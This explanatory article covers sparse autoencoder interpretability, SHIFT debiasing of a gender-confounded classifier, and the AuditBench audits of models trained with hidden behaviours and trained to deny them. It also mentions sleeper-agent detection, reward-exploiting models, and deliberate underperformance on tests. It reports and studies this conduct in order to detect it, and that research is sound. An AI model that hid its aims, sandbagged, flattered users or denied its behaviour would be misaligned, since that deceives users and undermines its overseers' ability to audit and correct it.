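# Tasks where unsupervised dictionary features succeeded and supervised methods could not

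## What dictionary features are, and what supervised methods need

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It breaks that activity into thousands or millions of parts called features, and researchers don't specify in advance what the features should represent. The full set of learned features is called a dictionary. The technique is part of interpretability, the study of what neural networks learn and how they produce their outputs, and it spread quickly after 2023. In 2025, two large evaluations found that simpler methods, which start from labelled examples or a stated concept, usually beat it at detecting and steering concepts. Its defenders reply that those evaluations tested only concepts named beforehand, whereas a dictionary is most useful for finding things that nobody had thought to name.

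### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers called its activations. A list of $d$ numbers can be drawn as an arrow in a space of $d$ dimensions, called activation space, and the arrow points in some direction in that space. In some layers each number is the output of one artificial neuron, and the obvious way to interpret the network would be to find out what each neuron responds to.

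In language models that mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition: the network has more features than neurons, so it represents each feature as a direction across many neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this in very small networks that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Because these directions aren't all perpendicular,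 one active feature looks like faint activity in some of the others, but rare features are seldom active together, so the network can tolerate the noise. Large networks also have room for far more features, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that superposition in real language models remains a hypothesis. Neurons can also mix concepts for other reasons. Bricken and colleagues consider a network with a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common situations that each call for a different next token. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the network gets that one right and guesses among three tokens in the others, for an average loss of $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If it fires in two, the network always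 guesses between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron, which has the lower loss. On either account, single neurons are the wrong unit, so researchers look for directions instead.

### The autoencoder

The working assumption is that an activation $x$ is roughly a sum of a few feature directions:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, an arrow of length one, $z_i$ is its strength on this token, and $b$ is a fixed offset. For any given token nearly all the $z_i$ are zero. Nobody knows the directions or the strengths beforehand, and the autoencoder has to learn both. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard version as an encoder, which computes the strengths, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from them:

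$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the columns of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ are the feature directions. Training adjusts the weights to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The formula has two terms, neither of which uses labels. The left-hand term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The other is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of all the strengths, weighted by $\lambda$. The penalty pushes the autoencoder to reconstruct each token's activation from few features.

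For example, two neurons can represent three features with directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (-0.6, -0.8)$. Let the biases be zero and let the encoder use the same directions as the decoder. Suppose only feature 3 is present, at strength 5, so the activation is $x = (-3, -4)$. The encoder takes the dot product of $x$ with each direction and gets −3, −4 and 5. ReLU turns these into $z = (0, 0, 5)$, and the decoder returns $5 d_3 = (-3, -4)$, which equals $x$. Neither neuron alone would be enough to measure feature 3, since each also changes with one other feature.

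This works because only one feature was active. If features 1 and 3 are both present at strength 5, the activation is $(2, -4)$, but the encoder outputs strengths of 2, 0 and 2, so the reconstruction is $(0.8, -1.6)$, far from the original activation.

The L1 penalty also has a side effect that the example makes visible. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the perfect reconstruction of $(-3, -4)$ costs $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$. An autoencoder that reports a strength of 4.95 instead pays 0.0025 for the error and 0.495 for the penalty, 0.4975 in all. So it learns to understate, an effect known as shrinkage. Gao and colleagues avoid it with the TopK form, which keeps the $k$ largest strengths, sets the rest to zero and drops the penalty:

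$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}})), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$$

With $k = 1$ the example gives $(0, 0, 5)$ and a loss of zero.

Real dictionaries are much larger. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activation vectors to split a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4. Of these, 7% were dead, meaning they had stopped activating.

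### From a feature to a description

After training, a feature is a direction with a number but no name. To find out what it responds to, researchers run many texts through the model and record how strongly the feature activates on each. They then show a language model some texts with high activations and some with low ones, and ask what the high group shares that the low group lacks. The low group helps rule out descriptions that fit every text. If the whole collection consists of news headlines, for example, "news headline" fits the high group but doesn't explain why the feature activates more strongly on those texts than on the others.

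The resulting sentence is the feature's description. To score it, a language model marks which texts in a set fit the description, and researchers compare those marks with how strongly the feature fires on each text. A description can score well and still be too broad, such as "the word *stop*" for a feature that fires only on phrases like "don't stop".

### What a probe and a steering vector need

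Supervised methods start from the other end, with the concept. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a chosen property from a model's activations $h$:

$$\hat{y} = g(W h + b)$$

The function $g$ turns the raw score into a prediction, such as a probability. To fit $W$ and $b$, researchers need texts that are already labeled, such as tweets marked happy or not happy. The probe shows whether the property can be predicted from the activations, but not whether the model uses it.

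A steering vector serves to change behaviour. In its commonest form it is a difference between two averages, which researchers add to the activations while the model runs:

$$v = \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{wanted}] - \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{unwanted}], \qquad \tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the intervention. The method first needs two contrasting sets of texts. For refusal, these are prompts that the model refuses and similar prompts that it answers. Researchers also have to choose a layer and a token position, usually by trying several.

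The labels don't have to cover the exact behaviour under investigation. Barez and colleagues describe a detector that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a trigger appears in the prompt. The detector's direction came from generic pairs, such as a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, answered once with yes and once with no. None of the pairs contained the trigger or the harmful behaviour, but the detector still separated triggered from untriggered prompts with a score above 99%, where chance is 50%. A probe can therefore generalise somewhat beyond its training examples, though someone first had to guess that it should look for danger.

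### Known and unknown concepts

*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) divides the uses of sparse autoencoders by whether the concept is an input or an output. It is an input in detection and steering, as when a researcher asks whether a text mentions dogs, and an output in discovery, as when a researcher asks what makes people click on some headlines. The paper calls a concept unknown when the researcher could not have specified it beforehand as the answer to the question, even if the concept itself is familiar. For example, a researcher who studies headlines knows what surprise is but may not know that it predicts clicks. Whether a concept is unknown therefore depends on the question, and the same concept can be unknown for one study and known for the next.

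Bricken and colleagues found an early example. Their smallest dictionary had one feature for base64, a code that writes arbitrary computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The larger dictionary had three. One responded mainly to the letters in such strings and another to the digits, but the third followed no obvious rule. Then they noticed that a token it responded to strongly was the code for six spaces in a row. The feature turned out to fire on base64 strings that decode into readable text. Anyone could have labelled such strings and trained a probe to find them, but only after thinking to look for that category.

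Barez and colleagues draw much the same distinction, starting from the methods. They say supervised techniques suit predefined concepts and often do better on them, but cannot find features that nobody knew about. Their agreement adds some support because Peng and colleagues are not neutral. One of the two main examples of successful discovery that Peng and colleagues give is earlier work led by Movva.

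### Three meanings of "could not"

To say that supervised methods could not do a task may mean any of three things:

- **No labels exist.** A researcher may suspect that a classifier relies on the wrong cue, and be able to name the cue, but have only data in which the cue and the right answer always occur together.
- **Nobody can name the concept.** There is then nothing to label.
- **The supervised method did worse.** Someone ran it, with the labels it needs, and the dictionary beat it.

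In most of the successes credited to dictionaries, the concept had no labeled data or no name, so no probe was run for comparison. Missing labels are the weaker obstacle, since a language model can now write examples for almost any concept that has a name. Peng and colleagues describe a 2025 benchmark built from a list of 500 concepts, with texts generated with and without each one. A missing name is harder to get around, but once the concept has been found, one can label data for it and train a probe.

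Even without a probe, there are alternatives to a dictionary that don't need labels for the concept. One can show a language model the texts and prompt it to propose concepts. Older tools for text include topic models, which group words that tend to occur together, and counts of short word sequences. To compare two models, Kempf and colleagues (2026) had a language model extract and summarise the differences between many pairs of responses. Barez and colleagues report that this method matched a sparse autoencoder on many dimensions.

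Other methods also break activations into parts without labels. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tests whether such methods can rediscover image categories, such as "person" and "toilet", that were withheld from their training. The sparse autoencoder beat principal component analysis and k-means clustering, whose best match for "person" fired on roads. Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation, another classical technique, found both "person" and "toilet". The experimenters already knew the categories, so the test is a stand-in for discovery, but it compares the sparse autoencoder with methods that had the same information.

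### The common procedure

The discovery tasks have very different subjects and share four steps.

1. **List the features.** Researchers train a sparse autoencoder, or take a published one, and record which features are active on the relevant texts.
2. **Select by a criterion.** The question supplies the criterion. It might be that a feature's strength goes up with the number of clicks, that the feature is stronger in one model than in another, or that ablating it (setting its activation to zero or to its average) changes a classifier's answer.
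3. **Describe** the few features that remain.
4. **Verify** that the concept in the description really meets the criterion.

A 2025 study of rhyme by Lindsey and colleagues, summarised by Peng and colleagues, goes through all four. A language model wrote a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it" and whose second ended with "rabbit". The researchers wanted to know whether the model had planned the rhyme or improvised it at the end of the second line. They used a close relative of the sparse autoencoder to find the features active after the first line, before the model began the second. One was described as "words rhyming with 'it'", and another was for "rabbit". Interventions on the model then confirmed that it had planned the rhyme. A vaguer feature, such as one for animals in general, would have left the question open.

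Only the listing step is always unsupervised. Learning what makes headlines popular, for example, requires click counts, which are labels on the outcome. But nobody has to mark which headlines contain surprise until surprise has come up as a candidate.

Researchers can often verify a hypothesis without the dictionary. Once a concept has a description, a person or a language model can mark which headlines contain it, and the researcher can check whether the marks predict clicks. Claims about a model's inner workings also need an intervention, typically ablating the feature or steering along its direction, to see whether the behaviour changes as predicted. Peng and colleagues add that discovery can tolerate imperfect features because verification follows it. A feature that misses half of the surprising headlines would be a poor detector of surprise, but it can still lead a researcher to the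 right hypothesis.

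## Removing a spurious signal from a classifier without labels for it

If every professor in a classifier's training data is a man and every nurse is a woman, the classifier can learn to tell men from women and still make almost no mistakes on that data. Gender is then a spurious signal, because it goes with the right answer but the classifier shouldn't use it. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained a classifier on such data, then removed most of its dependence on gender without using gender labels or examples of male nurses or female professors. Their method, SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), uses dictionary features to list what the classifier relies on, and a person decides which of those features are irrelevant to the task and should be removed.

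### Male professors and female nurses

The biographies come from Bias in Bios, a dataset that labels each biography with its subject's profession and gender. Marks and colleagues made two sets from it. They trained the classifier solely on the ambiguous set, which contains only male professors and female nurses. They tested it on the balanced set, which contains equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses.

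The classifier uses activations from Pythia-70M, a small language model with 70 million parameters. The researchers run each biography through the model, average the second-to-last layer's activations over all tokens, and fit a linear classifier to the averages. This probe is meant to predict profession, but its training labels would fit gender equally well.

On the balanced set this probe gets the profession right 61.9% of the time. If one reads its answers as guesses about gender, with "professor" meaning "man", they are right 87.4% of the time. These two numbers are enough to work out how it does on each kind of biography. Let $s$ be its accuracy on the kinds it saw in training, and $u$ its accuracy on male nurses and female professors, which it never saw. For a male nurse, a wrong guess about profession is a right guess about gender, so the profession accuracy $P$ and the gender accuracy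 $G$ are

$$P = \frac{s + u}{2}, \qquad G = \frac{s + (1 - u)}{2}$$

Solving these gives $s = P + G - 0.5 = 0.993$ and $u = P - G + 0.5 = 0.245$. The probe is nearly perfect on the groups in its training data but misclassifies about three quarters of the male nurses and female professors.

### Why ordinary debiasing has nowhere to start

Researchers have many ways to make a classifier ignore a spurious signal such as gender. They can give more weight to rare combinations of the signal and the label, train to maximize accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst, or erase the direction in activation space that predicts the signal. Marks and colleagues point out that nearly all such methods need some labelled data in which the spurious signal predicts the answer less well than the intended signal does.

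The ambiguous training set contains no male nurses, so a method can't give them extra weight. Erasing gender doesn't work either, because the gender and profession labels are identical in this set. A gender probe trained on it would be the same as the profession probe, and erasing its direction would erase both concepts.

Marks and colleagues argue that real cases can resemble this extreme setup. The examples of each class may come from different sources, so a classifier can tell the class from the source. Or a language model may train on human approval in a setting where "the overseer approves of this" and "this is actually good" predict the rewards equally well.

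One way around the problem, which the SHIFT paper didn't test, is to write sentences about men and women that mention no profession, train a gender probe on them, and erase the probe's direction. But a researcher would have to suspect gender first, which SHIFT doesn't require.

### Scoring a feature's effect

Marks and colleagues trained separate dictionaries for the model's word embeddings and for the outputs of each layer and its main components. Each dictionary has 32,768 features, so there are hundreds of thousands in total. The first step is to find the few that change the classifier's answers.

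They measure the classifier's performance on a biography $x$ with correct label $y$ by its loss, which is low when the classifier is confident and right:

$$m(x) = -\log C(y \mid x)$$

Here $C(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. The effect of a feature is the change in this loss when its strength $a$ goes to zero:

$$\mathrm{IE} = m(x \mid \mathrm{do}(a = 0)) - m(x)$$

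The "do" means the researchers set the strength by hand while the rest of the model runs as usual. A positive effect means the classifier was relying on the feature.

Computing this exactly would take a separate run of the model for every feature on every biography. A shortcut called attribution patching uses the slope of the loss instead, meaning how fast $m$ changes as $a$ changes:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}} = -a\, \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

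One forward and one backward pass through the model give the slopes of all the features at once.

The shortcut can underestimate a feature's effect when the classifier's probability for its answer is already close to 1. Suppose that a feature for "she" has strength $a = 2$ in a nurse's biography, and that the probability of "nurse" is $\sigma(1.5a + 0.5)$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1 + e^{-t})$. With the feature, the probability is 0.97 and the loss is 0.03. Without it, the probability drops to 0.62 and the loss rises to 0.47, so the true effect is 0.44. But at full strength the slope of the loss is only −0.044, because weakening the feature slightly hardly changes the probability. The shortcut therefore gives $2 \times 0.044 \approx 0.09$, about a fifth of the true effect.

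A more careful version, based on integrated gradients, averages the slope at ten strengths between zero and the full value. In this example it gives 0.50, which is much closer. Marks and colleagues could use it because their model is so small. In their tests, the simple shortcut was mostly accurate but underestimated effects in the earliest parts of the model.

They then sum each feature's effects over the tokens of a biography, average the sums over biographies, and keep the 67 features whose average effect is larger than 0.1 in either direction. A feature for "she" and a feature for "nurse" both help on the ambiguous set, so the score doesn't separate gender from profession, and a person has to sort the features.

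### What the human judge adds

For each of the 67 features, the researchers looked at the passages where it fires most strongly in the Pile, a large collection of general text, and at which tokens became more or less likely when they ablated it. They used no further biographies. One feature responds to female-related words in texts about women's lives and makes words like "husband" and "née" more likely, so they judged it irrelevant to profession. They kept another that responds to "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse). In all, they judged 55 features irrelevant and set them to zero. As an optional last step, they refitted the linear classifier on the same ambiguous set with those features still ablated.

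The judge supplies knowledge of what the task means in place of labels for the spurious signal. The training data fit "professor or nurse" and "man or woman" equally well, so no algorithm can determine from those data alone which distinction the researcher wants. The judge resolves this with 67 decisions about features, whereas other methods would need labeled biographies from all four combinations of profession and gender. SHIFT still needs the profession labels and a person who understands the task, but that person doesn't have to know the spurious signal in advance, because any feature unrelated to the job should look irrelevant.

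The method works only if people can interpret the features. Marks and colleagues planned to have a person judge neurons instead, but dropped the plan because they could interpret almost none of the influential ones. They also asked machine learning researchers to rate the interpretability of the features and neurons that mattered most to the biography classifier. The features averaged 81.5 out of 100 and the neurons 36.0.

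### Results against the alternatives

Among the alternatives to dictionary features, concept bottleneck probing uses the most similar information. The researchers chose 20 keywords about the two professions, such as "hospital" and "tenure". They measured how similar each biography's activations were to each keyword's, and trained a classifier on those 20 similarities alone.

The comparison also includes two "skylines", which use information unavailable to SHIFT. One ablates the 55 features that contribute most to gender accuracy on the balanced set, and the other ablates the 55 neurons that contribute most. The oracle is a classifier trained on the balanced set. All figures are percent accuracy on balanced data, and "worst group" is the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

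| Classifier | Information beyond the ambiguous set | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 20 keywords | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | Judgements on 67 features | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | Judgements on 67 features | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Neuron skyline | Gender labels on balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
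| Feature skyline | Gender labels on balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Oracle | Profession labels on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

A classifier that ignored gender would score about 50% in the gender column, and SHIFT comes close. By the same algebra as before, SHIFT raises accuracy on male nurses and female professors from 24.5% to 84.5%, and to 91.1% with retraining. Accuracy on female nurses and male professors, the groups the classifier was trained on, falls from 99.3% to 92.5% because the gender cue had helped there. *Sparse Feature Circuits* claims on its project page that SHIFT performs as well as training on balanced data. With retraining, that is true of profession accuracy, but accuracy on the worst group is still 2.9 points lower than with balanced data.

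SHIFT and the feature skyline both reach 88.5% accuracy on profession. The person who read the features chose about as well as a procedure with gender labels, which is the best evidence that human judgement can replace the labels here. SHIFT also seems to beat the skyline by 13 points on the worst group, but the skyline's figure of 62.9% doesn't fit its other two results. If the groups were equal in size, those results imply an average of 84.2% on male nurses and female professors, and 92.8% on the other two groups. A group at 62.9% would put the other group in its pair above 105%, so either the groups differed in size or the figure is a mistake.

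The neuron skyline does much worse even with labels, which suggests that the dictionary matters, though 55 neurons may be too few. In a grammar test in the same paper, Marks and colleagues could explain most of the model's performance with fewer than 100 features and reconstruction errors, but needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half.

Concept bottleneck probing, which starts from named concepts, is the more important comparison because it removes most of the bias without a dictionary or gender labels. It scores 5 points lower than SHIFT on profession and 8 points lower on the worst group. That is a real advantage for SHIFT, but it was measured with one list of keywords and one very small model, and the table has no error bars.

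### Retraining, and features that are missing

Retraining helps because ablating the gender features also disturbs some of the profession signal. The retrained classifier can put more weight on the remaining profession features, and it is unlikely to relearn gender because most of the gender features are gone. If the ablation is incomplete, however, the classifier can still use the gender signal that remains.

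In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) repeated the experiment with dictionaries cut to an eighth of their width, so that many features were missing. SHIFT then reached only 80.5% on profession, with gender at 68.2%. Retraining left the numbers almost unchanged, at 80.0% and 68.8%. This seriously limits the method, since a judge can't reject a feature that isn't in the dictionary.

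To fix this, Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned the dictionaries on text similar to a few of the biographies. With full-width dictionaries, this raised worst-group accuracy before retraining from 76.0% to 88.5%. However, they used gender labels on balanced data to choose the features, as in the feature skyline, rather than human judgement. Their figures for ordinary dictionaries are nonetheless identical to those Marks and colleagues got using human judgement, so some of the gain may come from how they chose the features.

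Casademunt and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea in concept ablation fine-tuning, but do the ablation during fine-tuning instead of afterwards.

### Is gender too easy?

The experiment doesn't test Marks and colleagues' claim that SHIFT works even when nobody knows the spurious signal beforehand, though the procedure makes the claim plausible. They built the ambiguous set around gender and then inspected the features themselves, so the judges already knew the answer. Gender is also about the first thing anyone would suspect in a dataset of professors and nurses. A proper test would hide the spurious signal from whoever judges the features.

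Gender is also an easy case because single words reveal it. A biography quoted in the Alignment Forum post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* begins "She remains actively involved with the Burn Treatment Center", where "She" is enough to reveal the gender. Marks and colleagues report that many of their 67 features simply detect gendered pronouns or names.

The best evidence on this point comes from *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024), which varied where in the model gender features were ablated. The probe's profession accuracy was 59% without ablation, 88% after ablating features in 16 dictionaries, as in the original experiment, and 86% after ablating features in the embedding dictionary alone. At the embedding stage the model hasn't yet combined a word with its context, so a feature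 there can only respond to which token it is. Ablating gender features there is close to deleting "she", "her" and women's names from the text, which somebody who suspected the probe was relying on gender could do with search-and-replace.

The same experiments also show that SHIFT doesn't depend on the embedding stage. Accuracy was still 81% with only the dictionaries from two later layers, and 90% with a single TopK dictionary from a later layer. By those layers the model has mixed information across words, so the features needn't be simple word detectors.

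Karvonen and colleagues also tried a different pair of concepts, the sentiment of Amazon reviews and the type of product, and report that their findings held. Sentiment is less tied to a handful of words than gender is, but the experimenters again chose the cue. Nobody has yet shown the method working on a cue that was both unknown to the judge and spread thinly through the text, such as a writing style that happens to indicate the data's source.

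### An automatic version that uses the labels again

Karvonen and colleagues mainly wanted to turn SHIFT into a benchmark for comparing dictionaries. They call it spurious correlation removal, and it's now part of SAEBench, a public suite of tests for sparse autoencoders. A person can't read dozens of features for every dictionary in a large comparison, so the benchmark needs another way to choose which features to ablate.

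In one version, a language model replaces the judge. It reads the passages where a feature fires and rates from 0 to 4 how closely the feature relates to each of several concepts. The benchmark then ablates the influential features that the model rates as unrelated to the intended concept. The model's ratings agreed only moderately with the researchers' own, even after they adjusted the prompt using 60 examples they had labelled by hand. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.58 for profession and 0.44 for gender. So gender features weren't especially easy to recognise, at least for this model.

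The simpler version has no judge. Researchers train a second probe to predict the spurious signal itself, using labels for it, and rank the features by how much they contribute to that probe:

$$I(a, c) = (d_a \cdot P)\,(\bar{a}_{\mathrm{pos}} - \bar{a}_{\mathrm{neg}})$$

Here $d_a$ is the feature's direction, $P$ now stands for the second probe's weights, and the last bracket is the feature's average strength on texts with concept $c$ minus its average strength on texts without it. A feature scores high if it points the same way as the gender probe and is stronger on average for one gender. The benchmark ablates the features with the highest scores.

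Karvonen and colleagues say in a footnote that this is the feature skyline from the original paper. It needs someone to name gender as the signal to remove and to supply gender labels, and SHIFT required neither. The substitution is reasonable for ranking dictionaries because it takes seconds to compute, and scores with and without the language model's filter had a correlation of 0.81. But it doesn't test whether a dictionary can help someone who has no gender labels. Someone who has them can also use the ordinary erasure methods, which Karvonen and colleagues say they weren't trying to beat.

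The benchmark's score is the share of the possible improvement that ablation achieves:

$$S = \frac{A_{\mathrm{ablated}} - A_{\mathrm{base}}}{A_{\mathrm{oracle}} - A_{\mathrm{base}}}$$

With the profession accuracies from the original experiment, SHIFT without retraining scores $(88.5 - 61.9)/(93.0 - 61.9) = 26.6/31.1 \approx 0.86$. By the same formula, concept bottleneck probing scores 0.69 and the neuron skyline 0.44.

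The benchmark doesn't always remove the signal that a user would call spurious. On Pythia-70M, ablating gender features with the best dictionary raised profession accuracy for professors and nurses from 72% to 91%. But when Karvonen and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the larger Gemma-2-2B, it mostly learned profession, even though gender would have fitted the labels just as well. With large training batches, its gender accuracy was below 55%, so there was hardly any bias to remove. They switched to smaller batches, which made the probe use both signals, and then ablated profession features instead. Gender accuracy rose from 64% to 83%, while profession accuracy fell from 86% to 65%. This reversed test still measures whether a dictionary separates two concepts, but the need for it suggests that the bias SHIFT removed came partly from using a weak model and from the way the probe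 was trained.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Some recent scores on the benchmark are far lower than 0.86. In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) ablated the top 20 gender features on Pythia-70M for four pairs of professions and got scores between 0.003 and 0.066. If the base and oracle accuracies were the same as in the original experiment, a score of 0.066 would mean an accuracy gain of about 2 percentage points, compared with 27 for SHIFT.

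Much of that gap probably comes from differences in setup. Marks and colleagues ablated 55 features across many parts of the model, with dictionaries trained on about 2 billion tokens. Gadgil and colleagues ablated 20 features in one layer, with dictionaries trained on 100 million tokens. Ablating in a single layer can't be the whole explanation, because Karvonen and colleagues reached 90% that way with a TopK dictionary. So neither the low score nor the 0.86 shows whether dictionaries in general succeed at this task.

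Gadgil and colleagues combined eight dictionaries in two ways. When they trained each one on the errors left by those before it, the combination scored 0.066 on professors and nurses, better than the 0.047 for one large dictionary with the same number of features. When they trained the eight independently from different random starting points, the combination scored only 0.021. They suggest that the independent dictionaries contain many near-copies of the same gender features, so others still carry the signal after the top 20 are removed. If so, this is also a problem for anyone who uses SHIFT, because a human judge would have to find all the copies.

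*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) trains the autoencoder with each feature's encoder direction tied to its decoder direction. On Pythia-160M, this improved the benchmark score at every level of sparsity. On Gemma-2-2B, it did slightly worse than standard training when about 110 or fewer features were active at a time, and better above that. Both papers compare dictionaries only with other dictionaries on this test, so neither shows whether a dictionary is a better choice than a simpler method.

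In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) tested whether they could remove stereotypes from a larger model, Gemma-2-9B, without removing its ability to recognise demographic groups. For race and gender stereotypes about professions, ablating the features with the largest attributed effect reduced the bias, and the model still recognised names as accurately as before. For stereotypes about education, ablating features chosen by correlation worked better. They could tell which rule for choosing features worked because they had named the groups in advance and could measure bias and recognition separately. Someone using SHIFT on an unknown cue has no such measurements, so they have to pick a rule without knowing whether it suits the cue.

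## Auditing a model trained with a hidden objective

In an alignment audit, investigators search a model for undesired aims or behaviours that nobody has described to them. This is a stricter test than the experiment on professors and nurses, where the people judging the features already knew that the spurious signal was gender. In 2025 Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran an audit as a game in which four teams tried to find the hidden objective of a model trained to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of the four teams succeeded. Their techniques included sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

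A single auditing game can't show how much the SAEs contributed. A team that uses several techniques may succeed because of any of them, and nobody can replay the game with people who already know the answer. Bricken, Wang and colleagues avoided the second problem later in 2025 by replacing the human auditors with language model agents, but they still had only one model to audit. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models and gave the agent one extra tool at a time to compare its success with and without each tool.

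### Fifty-six models and one investigator

The models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model from Meta. Each plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in almost every conversation, while others depend on the context. One model gives only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and treats everyone else normally, and another slightly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy.

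There are four models for each behaviour. Two learned it from conversations that demonstrate it, and two from 40,000 invented documents that describe PRISM-4 behaving that way. Both models in each pair were then trained not to admit the behaviour, one more strongly than the other.

The investigator is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It can always chat with the target model and choose the target's standing instructions. It has no other tools in the default setting and one additional tool in each of the other 12 settings. The agent investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens, excluding tool output, and then lists ten guesses. Another language model checks whether any of the guesses matches the hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each model in each setting, for a total of 896 runs per setting.

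Because the agent is allowed ten guesses, a run counts as a success even if the agent ranked the right answer ninth and had little confidence in it. The success rate therefore measures how often the agent thought of the behaviour, even if it could not have made a convincing case for it.

### From activations to a list of features

The SAE tool turns the target's activations into a list of feature descriptions in five steps:

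1. The target model processes 50 fixed prompts that ask about the model itself and don't mention any particular behaviour. One asks what advice it would give to a successor AI.
2. At layer 50, a published SAE from the company Goodfire splits each token's activation into features. The tool keeps the 50 strongest at each token, with their descriptions.
3. Claude Haiku 4.5 removes the features that track only low-level properties of the text, such as syntax.
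4. The same model scores each token position on whether the remaining features share a theme. The tool discards positions that score below 0.4, on the assumption that a jumble of unrelated features is mostly noise.
5. The agent reads what is left and decides what to ask the target.

The filters reduce the very large raw output. If the prompts averaged 40 tokens, it would have 2,000 positions and 100,000 entries to read. Sheshadri and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.4 by trying a range of values on 12 of the models. Lower values let in too much noise, and higher ones removed too many positions.

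The audit lists, selects, describes and verifies features, as other discovery tasks do, but its selection criterion is weak. In SHIFT, a feature had to change the classifier's answers before anyone looked at it. In this audit, a feature only has to be strong and fit with its neighbours, neither of which has much to do with hidden behaviours. A feature that was just as strong in ordinary Llama would pass, although comparing the two models, as in model diffing, could rule it out.

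Goodfire also trained its SAE on ordinary Llama, not on the models under audit, so the tool can describe a hidden behaviour only in terms of features that Llama already had. The tool takes no input and always analyses the same 50 prompts, so an agent that suspects a particular behaviour can't check which features are active in a conversation it chooses.

### Success rates across all the models

With chat alone, the agent found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which has an auxiliary language model write many varied prompts at once, raised this to 58.0%. The tool is black-box, meaning it uses only the target's inputs and outputs.

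Honesty steering, a supervised method, produced the worst result. The researchers computed its steering vector from the contrast between an honest answer and a dishonest one. With this tool, the agent succeeded in 22.3% of runs, 13 percentage points below its rate with no tool. The steered models' answers often included false confessions of misalignment, and the agent wasted effort following them up.

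Another steering vector, built from different contrasting examples, did much better, so that result alone doesn't favour unsupervised methods. In their summary on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, Sheshadri and colleagues rank this better vector second among the tools that use the model's internals. SAEs rank lower, with "more limited signal", though they occasionally reveal a cluster of features directly relevant to the behaviour. How well steering worked seems to have depended on which contrasting examples the researchers chose.

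Activation oracles did best among the tools that use model internals. An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions in plain language about another model's activations, so it has no fixed dictionary of features with a short description for each. In AuditBench, the oracle describes the activation at every token of the same 50 prompts, five times per token. Among document-trained models with the weaker training, it beat the default agent on 8 of the 14 behaviours, although some of its answers were too general or noisy to be useful. But all the tools that use internals did worse than the black-box tools that generate many prompts.

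These results depend heavily on how the target model was trained. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for document-trained models with the weaker training and 22.2% for conversation-trained models with the stronger training. In the harder group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points, so SAEs can't have helped much there. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which group is closer to a future model with a real hidden aim.

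Prompting isn't always enough, however. Sheshadri and colleagues mention Taylor and colleagues' 2025 auditing games, in which black-box access was insufficient to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Access to a model's internals may matter more for detecting that kind of concealment, but this result doesn't show that SAEs in particular would help.

### AI regulation and hardcoded tests

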